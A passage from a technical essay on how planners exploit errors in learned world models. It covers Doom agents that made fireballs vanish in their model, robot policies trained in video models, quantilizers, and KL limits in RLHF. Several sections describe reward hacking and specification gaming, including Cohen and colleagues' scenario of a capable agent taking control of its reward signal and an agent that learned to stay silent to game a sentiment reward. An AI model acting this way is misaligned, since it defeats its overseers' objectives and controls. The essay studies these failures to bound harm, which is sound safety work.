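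The safe horizon cannot be any longer without further assumptions. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and can stand on either end of a ledge. In reality only the left end is slippery, and the robot falls from it with probability δ at each step. The model has the two ends swapped, so staying on the right is better than staying on the left by exactly G in reality, but worse by the same amount in the model.

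Typical reversals can be much smaller than the tight bound. For two exploitable pairs of three-state models with γ = 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the tight bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The rule of thumb gives bounds of 81 and 64, which are vacuous because total reward cannot exceed 10.

The weaker definition is seriously limited for safety because it counts a reversal only when the margin is large in both rankings. The robot's ramp is worse than the back route by 0.28 in the world but better by only 0.01 in the model. The pair stops counting as a reversal once ε reaches 0.01, but a planner that takes the top-ranked route will still choose the ramp. If the model ranks one policy above another by a margin m, the higher-ranked policy can be worse in reality by as much as 2G − m, so the possible loss grows as m shrinks.

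Engineers can also use the definition to decide when to replace a policy they trust. If they switch only when the model predicts an improvement of more than ε, the new policy can be worse than the old one by at most ε within the safe horizon. With ε = 0.02, the robot would stay on the back route because the ramp's predicted advantage is only 0.01.

### Planning less far ahead

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that planning over a shorter horizon can give better policies when the model is based on little data. They separate the discount factor used for planning from the one used to measure the policy's real performance, and they treat planning too far ahead as overfitting, in which a method fits chance patterns in its data.

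A planner with γ = 0 maximizes only the immediate reward, so if the rewards are known and have no ties, it chooses the same policy whatever the transition model predicts. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some transition model, and their number reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2) for |S| states and |A| actions. For the delivery robot, that is at least 4⁴⁹⁸ of the 4⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies. A low γ, or short horizon, therefore limits how many policies the planner could choose because of an error in the model.

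The experiments used 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and models fitted to between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The real discount factor was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, but the best discount factor for planning was on average between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of about two to three steps. It rose with the amount of data. The loss from planning typically fell and then rose as the horizon lengthened, because very short horizons left out useful consequences and very long ones relied on the model's errors.

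Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss with two terms. For rewards between 0 and 1, they are

[1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2/(1−γ)² · √(ln(2|S||A|N/p)/(2n)),

where γ_eval is the real discount factor, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planner's γ, n is the number of observations of each state and action, and p is the allowed probability of failure. The first term falls as the planner looks further ahead, and the second rises. But with γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.6, the first term alone is 97.5 out of a possible 100, so the bound explains the trade-off without predicting the good results of such short horizons. In the random problems, each action could lead to any of five states, so early choices probably had little effect on the distant future.

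The pattern also appeared in a tree-search planner, which builds a rough local model by simulating possible futures. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Jiang and colleagues also chose the discount factor by cross-validation, planning on part of the data and evaluating the result on the rest. The losses were close to those of the best fixed discount factor.

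A shorter planning horizon makes delayed harm easier to miss. At γ = 0.6, an accident 20 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so it has almost no effect on the plan, while at γ = 0.99 its weight is 0.82. The safe horizon does not solve this problem, because it uses the same discount factor for planning and for judging the result. A robot that plans 11 steps ahead with δ = 0.01 is protected against large reversals when policies are ranked by 11-step value, but ranking them by harm over the robot's whole deployment may give a quite different order.

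### From a possible reversal to actual harm

The exploitability theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but a particular optimizer may not find it. Skalse and colleagues stress the same point about reward hacking. They are much less worried when a reversal involves a complicated policy with a low predicted value, since a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. The reversed pair may also not include the policy the optimizer finally chooses. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner's predicted and real returns stayed close on a simulated swing-up task, probably because it planned over a short horizon and replanned at every step.

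A reversal in reward also doesn't have to increase harm. If the robot's reward is delivery speed, a reversal might only lead it to choose a slower route that is just as safe. But a model that ranks every route correctly by speed can still lead the planner to choose the most dangerous one.

Even a perfect ranking by harm is not enough for a safety claim, because the model can still underestimate the risk of every option. Suppose it predicts accident risks of 1% and 2% for two routes whose true risks are 30% and 60%. The ranking is right, so the model is not exploitable on these two routes, and the planner correctly chooses the first. But engineers who accept risks of up to 5% would deploy the robot, and it would have an accident on 30% of its trips.

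## What happened when policies were trained inside learned models

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran an early test of model exploitation in *World Models*. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a level of the video game Doom without letting it play the level. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counted as solving the level.

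Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which an agent moved at random. One network compressed each video frame to 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary search then looked for the small controller that survived longest in the model, and they ran that controller in the real game.

In the first experiments, the search found controllers that exploited flaws in the learned model. They moved in ways that kept the model's monsters from shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber say this happened because the controllers reached situations unlike the recorded ones, and because they could read the model's internal memory, which made it easier to find ways of manipulating the simulation. The recordings probably contained few long games, since a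 random player survives only 210 steps on average.

Adding randomness to the model made it harder for the policy to exploit the model's errors. The temperature setting controls how much the model's sampled frames vary. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Higher values make unlikely outcomes more common, and lower values make them rarer. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between runs.

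| Temperature | In the model | In the real game | Model minus game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the gap is 90% of the largest possible score. The monsters in that model never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any controller got a near-perfect score, and the search could produce this gap without exploiting anything. Because the scores could not guide the search, the resulting agent played about as well as a random one.

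The best agent was trained in a model that Ha and Schmidhuber had made more random than the one they fitted, by raising its temperature. Agents in the more random model sometimes died for no visible reason. That model underestimated how long its agent would survive, which is the safer error for a harm estimate. But Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by running the agents in the real game. Choosing by predicted score alone would have led to a temperature of 0.10, which produced the worst agent.

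### Robots that succeed only on video

Recent work trains robot arms in much the same way. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that has learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It then trains the policy further in a video world model, which generates the frames that would follow the robot's actions. The policy earns a reward when a small classifier labels the generated frames as showing success at the task.

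Sometimes the model's video shows a successful grasp when the same actions fail in reality. Rewarding the policy for such a grasp teaches it to repeat the failure. In the WoVR training curves, success in the model could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged behind. The paper plots this gap but doesn't give its size. The test environment was itself a simulator, a standard set of manipulation tasks called LIBERO.

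Jiang and colleagues made three main changes. They altered the video model so that long videos drift less. They started some simulated runs from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. They also paused training once to retrain the world model on 1,000 runs of the improved policy, and the two curves then moved closer together.

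*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the world model fixed and reduced the rewards instead. An additional network gives each eight-frame clip a hallucination score H from 0 to 1, and the policy receives 1 − αH times the reward. With α = 0.3, a simulated success with H = 0.5 earns 0.85 rather than 1.

People labelled 50 generated clips as hallucinated or sound to check the network's scores. Given one clip of each kind, the network scored the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time. Picking the clip with the lower image quality would have identified the hallucinated one only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the hallucinated clips in this small sample tended to look better than the sound ones.

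The next table gives success rates in percent. In the first three rows, the earlier method is WMPO, which uses a video model as an ordinary simulator. In the last two rows, it is WoVR without the retraining step.

| Test | Before training in a model | Earlier method | With the new corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, LIBERO (4 task sets) | 40.5 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, real Franka arm | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
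| Jiang and colleagues, real Piper arm | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, LIBERO (3 task sets) | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, real G1 robot | 67.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |

The improvement on the Franka arm, with 90 trials per policy, is far too large to be due to chance. On the G1 robot, the improvement was five more successes in 40 trials, which could easily be due to chance.

Even the earlier methods improved the average success rate in every row, so model errors limited the gains but did not eliminate them. The exception was the set of longest LIBERO tasks, where WMPO stayed at 13.8% and WoVR reached 35.8%. The robot policies may have suffered less than the Doom agents because they started out fairly competent and their training method limits how much each update can change them.

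Another WoVR experiment tested whether it matters which policy the world model's data comes from, apart from how much data there is. On two of the LIBERO task sets, the starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time. Training in a world model fitted to 1,500 runs of that policy raised this to 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more runs of the same policy to the world model's data gave 77.5%, while adding 1,000 runs of the improved policy instead gave 82.5%. This agrees with Ross and Bagnell's argument for collecting data with the current policy, although most of the gain came from training in the world model fitted only to the starting policy's runs.

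The HaWMPO correction did not always help. On one LIBERO task set, setting α to 0.3 lowered the success rate from 64.0% to 61.6%, while setting it to 1 raised the rate to 66.2%. As with the temperature in Doom, finding the best setting required tests outside the model.

### Small gaps over short horizons

The close match between predicted and real returns in *Dream-MPC* comes from a single task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The planner looked 15 steps ahead and, at each step, improved five candidate plans once. This took 75 model evaluations, while an older planner in the same comparison used 120,000. A planner that considers so few plans has little chance of finding the model's mistakes, so the close match may be due as much to weak optimization as to the short horizon.

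Planners like this one add up the predicted rewards over the horizon, then use a value network to estimate the total reward from there on. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, episodes in which the value network's estimates were further off had lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.74 depending on the planner. A prediction can therefore fail because of the value network as well as the world model.

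### Collapse with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the value network can cause a complete collapse even when the world model is perfect. They studied offline methods that fit a world model to a fixed set of recordings, start short simulated runs from recorded states, and train a policy and a value network on the results. These methods also penalize the policy for going where the model is uncertain, because their designers attribute the remaining failures to model error.

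If that explanation were right, a perfect model should help. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of three simulated robots and changed nothing else. With no uncertainty, the penalties fall to zero and the penalty-based methods become identical, so one set of results covers them all. In the table, 100 is roughly expert performance, and the data sets are named after the skill of the policies that produced them. The last column shows RAVL, which Sims and colleagues designed to fix the problem.

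| Robot and data | Standard method, learned model | Standard method, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
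| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The average score of the standard method fell from 97 to 39.

The cause is the length of the simulated runs. Designers keep them short to limit compounding errors, as Janner and colleagues do with branched rollouts. Suppose the delivery robot's logs cover squares 0 to 10 of a corridor, and each simulated run lasts five steps of at most one square. The robot can reach square 15 only on the last step of a run. Sims and colleagues call such a state "edge-of-reach".

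Training sets the value of a state to the reward there plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Square 15 appears in the simulated data as a next state but never as a state from which the robot acts, so training uses its value without correcting it. If the network happens to give square 15 a value of 1,000, then with γ = 0.99 square 14 gets about 990 and square 10 about 951. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no true value can exceed 100, but the policy still learns to head for square 15. A single network estimates all the values, so raising them for nearby squares can also raise the value of square 15, and the estimates can grow without limit.

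Model exploitation could also produce high value estimates, if the policy had found places where the model wrongly predicts huge rewards. Sims and colleagues checked this by recording the rewards in the simulated runs. To explain the value estimates, those rewards would have needed to be around 10⁸. They stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, rewards below 10 can't add up to more than 1,000.

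The collapse also occurred in a simple two-dimensional world with the true dynamics, where simulated runs lasted 10 steps and full episodes lasted 30. The policy improved at first, then began heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. Supplying the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely. RAVL approximates this fix by training several value networks and using the lowest of their estimates, since those estimates tend to differ for states whose values training never corrects.

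With the true dynamics, δ is zero, so by the simulation lemma every policy does exactly as well in the model as in the world. The lemma still held here, because the error was in the value network's estimate of the policy's return in the model. That estimate was enormous, but simulating the finished policy for full episodes would have shown that it fails.

This suggests a way to test whether the model caused a failure. If the policy also does badly in full simulated episodes, the training method is at fault. If it does badly only in the world, the model is wrong. By this test, model error caused the failures of the Doom agents that stopped the fireballs, since Ha and Schmidhuber scored them on full simulated games and used no value network. In the WoVR experiments, the success classifier is another possible source of error, because it can misjudge an accurate video.

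Given this result, the uncertainty penalties may have worked largely by accident. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties tend to be high where their value networks disagree, probably because the model is uncertain far from the recorded data, where the edge-of-reach states also lie. On one data set, blending the learned model into the true one made a penalty-based method fail, so a better model can make such a method worse. Sims and colleagues point out that the learned models in these benchmarks are already very accurate, so the value problem dominates. In other environments, model errors could matter as much or more.

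### Predicted success rates and real trials

Several groups use video world models to score finished policies, and measure the gap between those scores and the results of real trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compared a model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks, but predicted lower success rates than the real trials showed. The team also changed the scenes, for example by adding unfamiliar objects. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted which kinds of change would reduce performance most.

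Other models are too optimistic. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, but each policy had only five real runs per task, so one run changes a success rate by 20 points. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a line fitted to a baseline model's predictions put a policy that never succeeds at about 9% success, because the model showed failed grasps as completed. Further training reduced the average error against a conventional simulator from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The errors nearly cancelled across the 24 test conditions, leaving an overall bias of 0.4 points, so a small average bias can hide much larger errors for individual policies.

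Most of these studies emphasize correlation or ranking. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies over 540 evaluations, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) acknowledges that predicted and real success rates do not always match, but describes the predictions as useful for ranking policies. Neither a high correlation nor a correct ranking is enough for a safety claim, because the model can still underestimate every policy's risk.

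World models can also rank policies incorrectly. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models that generated each video in only two sampling steps ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) got the rankings right but reported difficulty simulating realistic contact with objects. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models using 324,000 short clips, which were joined into full episodes and checked against real runs. It found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than short-term visual realism.

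This evidence concerns evaluation, which is easier than planning. The six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* came from a public leaderboard, and the model only replayed the actions they had taken in real runs, so the policies could not react to its mistakes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

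### Task success, harm and δ

Success rates are a poor measure of harm because they count all failures equally. When WoVR tested a Franka arm on putting bread in a toaster, the original policy sometimes dropped the bread and sometimes never let go of it. Both count as failures, and so would crushing someone's hand. The Doom experiment is an exception because its score directly measures how long the agent avoids a catastrophe.

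The Google DeepMind team looked for harm by editing hazards into images of the robot's workspace and having the world model predict what the policy would do. When told to quickly grab a red block, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then saw the same behaviour in real trials with props. This shows that a world model can reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt, but the team reports no accident rates and doesn't say how many dangers the model missed. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds. The model also struggled to simulate contact, which many robot accidents involve, and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

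None of these experiments reports δ except the runs with the true dynamics, where it is zero. The video studies measure the average visual similarity between generated and real frames on held-out recordings, not total variation distance. Total variation would be of little use for raw video anyway, for the same reason as in the one-millimetre example.

We can still use a measured gap to calculate a lower limit on δ. In Doom at a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived 1,893 fewer steps than predicted, out of 2,100. By the undiscounted version of the tight bound, δ must be at least about 0.005. A model would be wrong by about this much if it predicted no deaths when the agent really had a 1-in-200 chance of dying at each step. But a safety claim needs an upper limit on δ, and even a small gap would not provide one, because the tested policies may never have reached the situations where the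 model is wrong.

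## Rare catastrophes and the choice of distance

Even a very small upper limit on δ does little to rule out rare catastrophes. Suppose a world model predicts that a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 steps, and engineers have shown that δ is at most 0.000001. The bound for T steps then guarantees only that the model's and the world's distributions over trajectories are at most 0.001 apart in total variation. The true chance of a catastrophe could be one in a thousand, a million times the prediction.

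Total variation gives an additive guarantee that the true probability is at most the predicted probability plus 0.001. Lowering the prediction to one in a trillion would barely change this limit. To be sure that the risk was below one in 100 million, the engineers would need a trajectory distance of about 10⁻⁸, and so a δ of about 10⁻¹¹.

A multiplicative guarantee suits rare events better. Suppose no trajectory is more than R times as likely in the world as in the model. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that include it, so no event can be more than R times as likely as predicted. With R = 10, a catastrophe with a predicted probability of 10⁻⁹ has a true probability of at most 10⁻⁸.

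The same argument works for cumulative harm, even if harm has no maximum. Expected harm is the sum of each trajectory's probability times its harm, so the true expected harm is at most R times the predicted expected harm. Bounds based on total variation need a maximum because they multiply the distance by the worst possible harm.

### What a KL limit allows

KL divergence lies between these two kinds of guarantee. Sort all trajectories into those that include the catastrophe and those that don't. Merging outcomes like this cannot increase the divergence, so if the catastrophe has true probability p and predicted probability p̂, then with the world first

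p ln(p/p̂) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p̂)) ≤ KL.

For a divergence of 0.1 nats (units based on natural logarithms) and a predicted probability p̂ = 10⁻⁹, the true probability p can be at most 0.68%. Pinsker's inequality alone gives a bound of about √(0.1/2), or 22%. The direct calculation is tighter because it uses the value of p̂, but its bound is still almost seven million times the predicted probability. The ratio can be this large because it enters the KL divergence only through its logarithm, about 16, which is then multiplied by p.

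A more confident prediction therefore does little to limit the true probability. If the model predicted 10⁻¹⁸, the true probability could still be 0.3%. To guarantee that the true probability is below 10⁻⁸ when the model predicts 10⁻⁹, the divergence would have to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

When the model is the first argument of the KL divergence, the log ratio for the catastrophe is multiplied by the model's tiny probability of it, which makes that term negligible. A divergence of 0.1 therefore allows the true probability of catastrophe to be as high as 9.5%.

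Stricter measures exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with Rényi divergences, which have an order α. For distributions P and Q, the divergence of order α is

D_α = ln(Σ P^α Q^(1−α))/(α−1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α grows without limit. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the sum of (P−Q)²/Q over all outcomes. Higher orders penalize large ratios more heavily. The table shows how high the true probability of a catastrophe could be if the model predicts one in a billion.

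| Limit on the distance between world and model | Highest true probability |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.1, model first | 9.5% |
| KL divergence of 0.1, world first | 0.7% |
| Total variation distance of 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Rényi divergence of 0.1, order 2, world first | 0.001% |
| Probability ratio of 10 | 0.000001% |

All these limits apply to whole trajectories, and one-step errors build up differently under each measure. KL divergences add, so a divergence of 0.0001 at every step becomes at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps. Probability ratios multiply, so if every next state is at most 1.01 times as likely as predicted, a trajectory of 1,000 steps can be about 21,000 times as likely as predicted. Keeping the total ratio below 10 requires a one-step ratio of at most 1.0023.

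### What training provides

Maximum likelihood training minimizes KL(world ‖ model), the more useful direction for rare events. But it controls only the average divergence over the data, so the divergence can be much larger in rarely logged states. If the catastrophe never appears in the data, assigning it zero probability doesn't increase the training loss.

Engineers can keep the probability ratio finite by making the model give every outcome some minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.001, no outcome can be more than 1,000 times as likely as predicted. However, the model then predicts at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at every step where catastrophe is a possible outcome, which is far too high for most purposes.

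### Quantilizers

The distances so far compare a model with the world. Engineers can also limit the distance between the policy they deploy and a base policy they trust, such as the behaviour of experienced human drivers. Both policies act in the real world, where people may already know roughly how much harm the base policy causes. If the deployed policy is close enough to the base policy in the right sense, its harm is limited too, however inaccurate the world model remains.

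Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this idea into a decision rule called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks all actions, which can be whole routes or policies, by their predicted value, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer behaves like a driver on one of the 10% of days with the highest predicted value.

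The bound on harm takes two lines. Let D(a) be the base policy's probability of action a, and let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer takes the actions above the cut-off with probability D(a)/q and the actions below it with probability zero. Its probability Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q, and

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy.

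A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the base policy's expected harm. This factor, 1/q, works like the coverage ratio, except that the engineers choose it in advance.

Suppose the delivery robot's human drivers use 100 routes equally often. One goes up the icy ramp, with a predicted risk of 1% and a true risk of 30%. The other 99 have a risk of 2%, both predicted and true. The drivers' average true risk is 2.28%. A planner that minimizes predicted risk always takes the ramp, so its true risk is 30%. A 0.1-quantilizer picks evenly among the ramp and nine other routes, so its true risk is 4.8%, under the guaranteed limit of 22.8%. A 0.01-quantilizer always takes the ramp, and its limit of 228% is vacuous because no risk can exceed 100%.

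A quantilizer also achieves the highest predicted value of any rule guaranteed to cause at most 1/q times the base policy's expected harm, however the unknown harm is spread across actions. Because all the harm might come from a single action, such a rule can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does. The best rule within that limit takes the actions with the highest predicted value as often as allowed until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

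### When quantilizing helps

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) notes that other researchers independently rediscovered quantilization for planning in learned world models. Carey splits an action's true value into an explicit reward, which is available to the system, and a hidden reward, which is not. Human demonstrations provide the base distribution, and their average hidden reward is at least −k. The best strategy depends on how extreme the hidden reward can be.

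If the hidden reward has an upper limit but no lower limit, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. When the upper limit is zero, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q.

If the hidden reward can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization, which loses at most c, or pure imitation, which loses at most k on average. Quantilizing with a q between 0 and 1 gives a worse guarantee than the better of these two. The demonstrators might very rarely take an extremely good action that makes up for losses on everything else, and a quantilizer could drop it.

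If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Long-run side effects are a problem for quantilizers for the same reason. Perhaps ordinary human actions often have enormous unforeseen consequences, some very good and others very bad. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and half have −1,000. The demonstrators' average is zero, but the top tenth of actions by predicted value could all be worth −1,000. The quantilizer bound still holds, because it applies only to losses. The demonstrators' losses average 500, so the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is 5,000, which rules nothing out because no action loses more than 1,000. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

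Quantilizers also behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a driver picks evenly among ten routes each day, and a path on one of them collapses if it is used ten days in a row. The chance that the driver causes a collapse in the first ten days is one in ten billion. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the top-ranked route every day, so if that route uses the path, the path will certainly collapse. The factor of 10 per decision has become 10¹⁰ over ten decisions. The factor stays at 10 if the harms of separate days simply add up, but the engineers would have to know that they do. Quantilizing whole ten-day plans also restores the factor of 10, if the engineers can sample and rank such plans.

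Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed explicit reward. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but was rewarded for being further to the right. In another, a one-legged hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the explicit reward was the game score, but Carey counted trapping the ball between two bumpers as a hidden loss. Agents trained to maximize the explicit reward exploited its flaws, and quantilizers did better than these agents by the true measure in all three tasks.

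Only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping robot did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations. On the car and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers were approximations learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so these results test the method more than the theorem.

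### KL limits in language models

Developers of language models often use KL divergence to keep a policy close to a base policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually reduce the score by a penalty proportional to the new policy's KL divergence from a reference model, KL(new policy ‖ reference model). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this was the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026.

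A limit on KL divergence restricts rare events much less than a quantilizer does. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution, and makes a one-in-a-billion event at most ten times as likely. But some other policies with the same divergence cause that event 13% of the time. A policy can cause it 52% of the time at 10 nats and 97% of the time at 20 nats.

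*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies whether such limits could control a very capable agent with an imperfect reward. It considers settings where getting near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent can do so only by taking control of the reward signal.

Cohen and colleagues find that a total variation limit fails even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted one. Suppose the drivers never cut across a playground, but the reward depends only on delivery time, and that route is the fastest. Under a total variation limit of 0.01, the planner does best by moving 0.01 of probability from the slowest routes to the playground route. This uses no more of the limit than moving the same probability to a route the drivers often use. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions that maximize the predicted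 reward become more likely. With a KL limit, the playground route would stay at probability zero, because any other value would make the divergence infinite.

### Why an imitator is not a trusted policy

In practice, the base policy is a model that has learned to imitate people, so it can give some probability to things they would never do. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions that are both close to a third can be infinitely far apart. Suppose the drivers never cross the playground, but an imitator trained on limited data assigns a 5% probability to their doing so. The divergence from drivers to imitator is only 0.05 nats. A policy that crosses the playground 5% of the time has a divergence of zero from the imitator but infinity from the drivers.

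More data would correct this mistake, but Cohen and colleagues prove that a related problem remains. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the trusted people's actions and gives simpler explanations more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an explanation halves its prior weight.

Any program that predicts the people well can be modified to switch to maximizing the reward once some event E happens. If the modification takes 20 bits, the new program has at least about a millionth of the original's weight. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors rely on the same kind of agreement with all past observations.

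When E does happen, the imitator still gives about a millionth of its probability to reward-maximizing behaviour. An agent that switches to this behaviour therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it goes on acting. The theorem's bound depends on how simply one can describe the event, the reward and the level of reward the agent aims for, and it includes a constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

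That code would take far more than 20 bits in most programming languages, so the theorem does not show that a limit of 20 nats would fail. It shows that the number of nats a switch requires doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime. More training data raises that number only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and this effect is extremely weak because the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

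### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent's design guaranteed that its total KL divergence from Mixtral stayed within 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

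With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The first few empty messages used up much of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral gave further empty messages high probability, so they added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less successfully.

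GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the agent spent at least as large a share of the time silent, even though its average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total divergence instead of divergence per token.

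A divergence of 10 nats is enough to restrict a model to one in 22,000 of its possible conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The agent therefore probably diverged more from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them.

The experiment confirms that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test what happens after an unprecedented event, or whether policies that get near-maximal reward are generally simple. The failure it produced was also harmless, since the agent only fell silent.

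### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose a driver brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1 under one explanation, and the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 under another. The imitator brakes with probability 0.7, swerves with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

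If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A policy's KL divergence from the people is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator limits both. If the people never do something, a policy with a finite divergence from the imitator never does it either.

The imitator asks for help less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, but nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it. They hesitate to recommend an ensemble where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation.

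Even an exact version would have the same weakness as KL divergence for events that trusted people cause rarely rather than never. If they cause an accident once in a billion trips, a KL limit of 10 nats still allows a policy to cause it on about half of its trips.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL limit

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the base policy's score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

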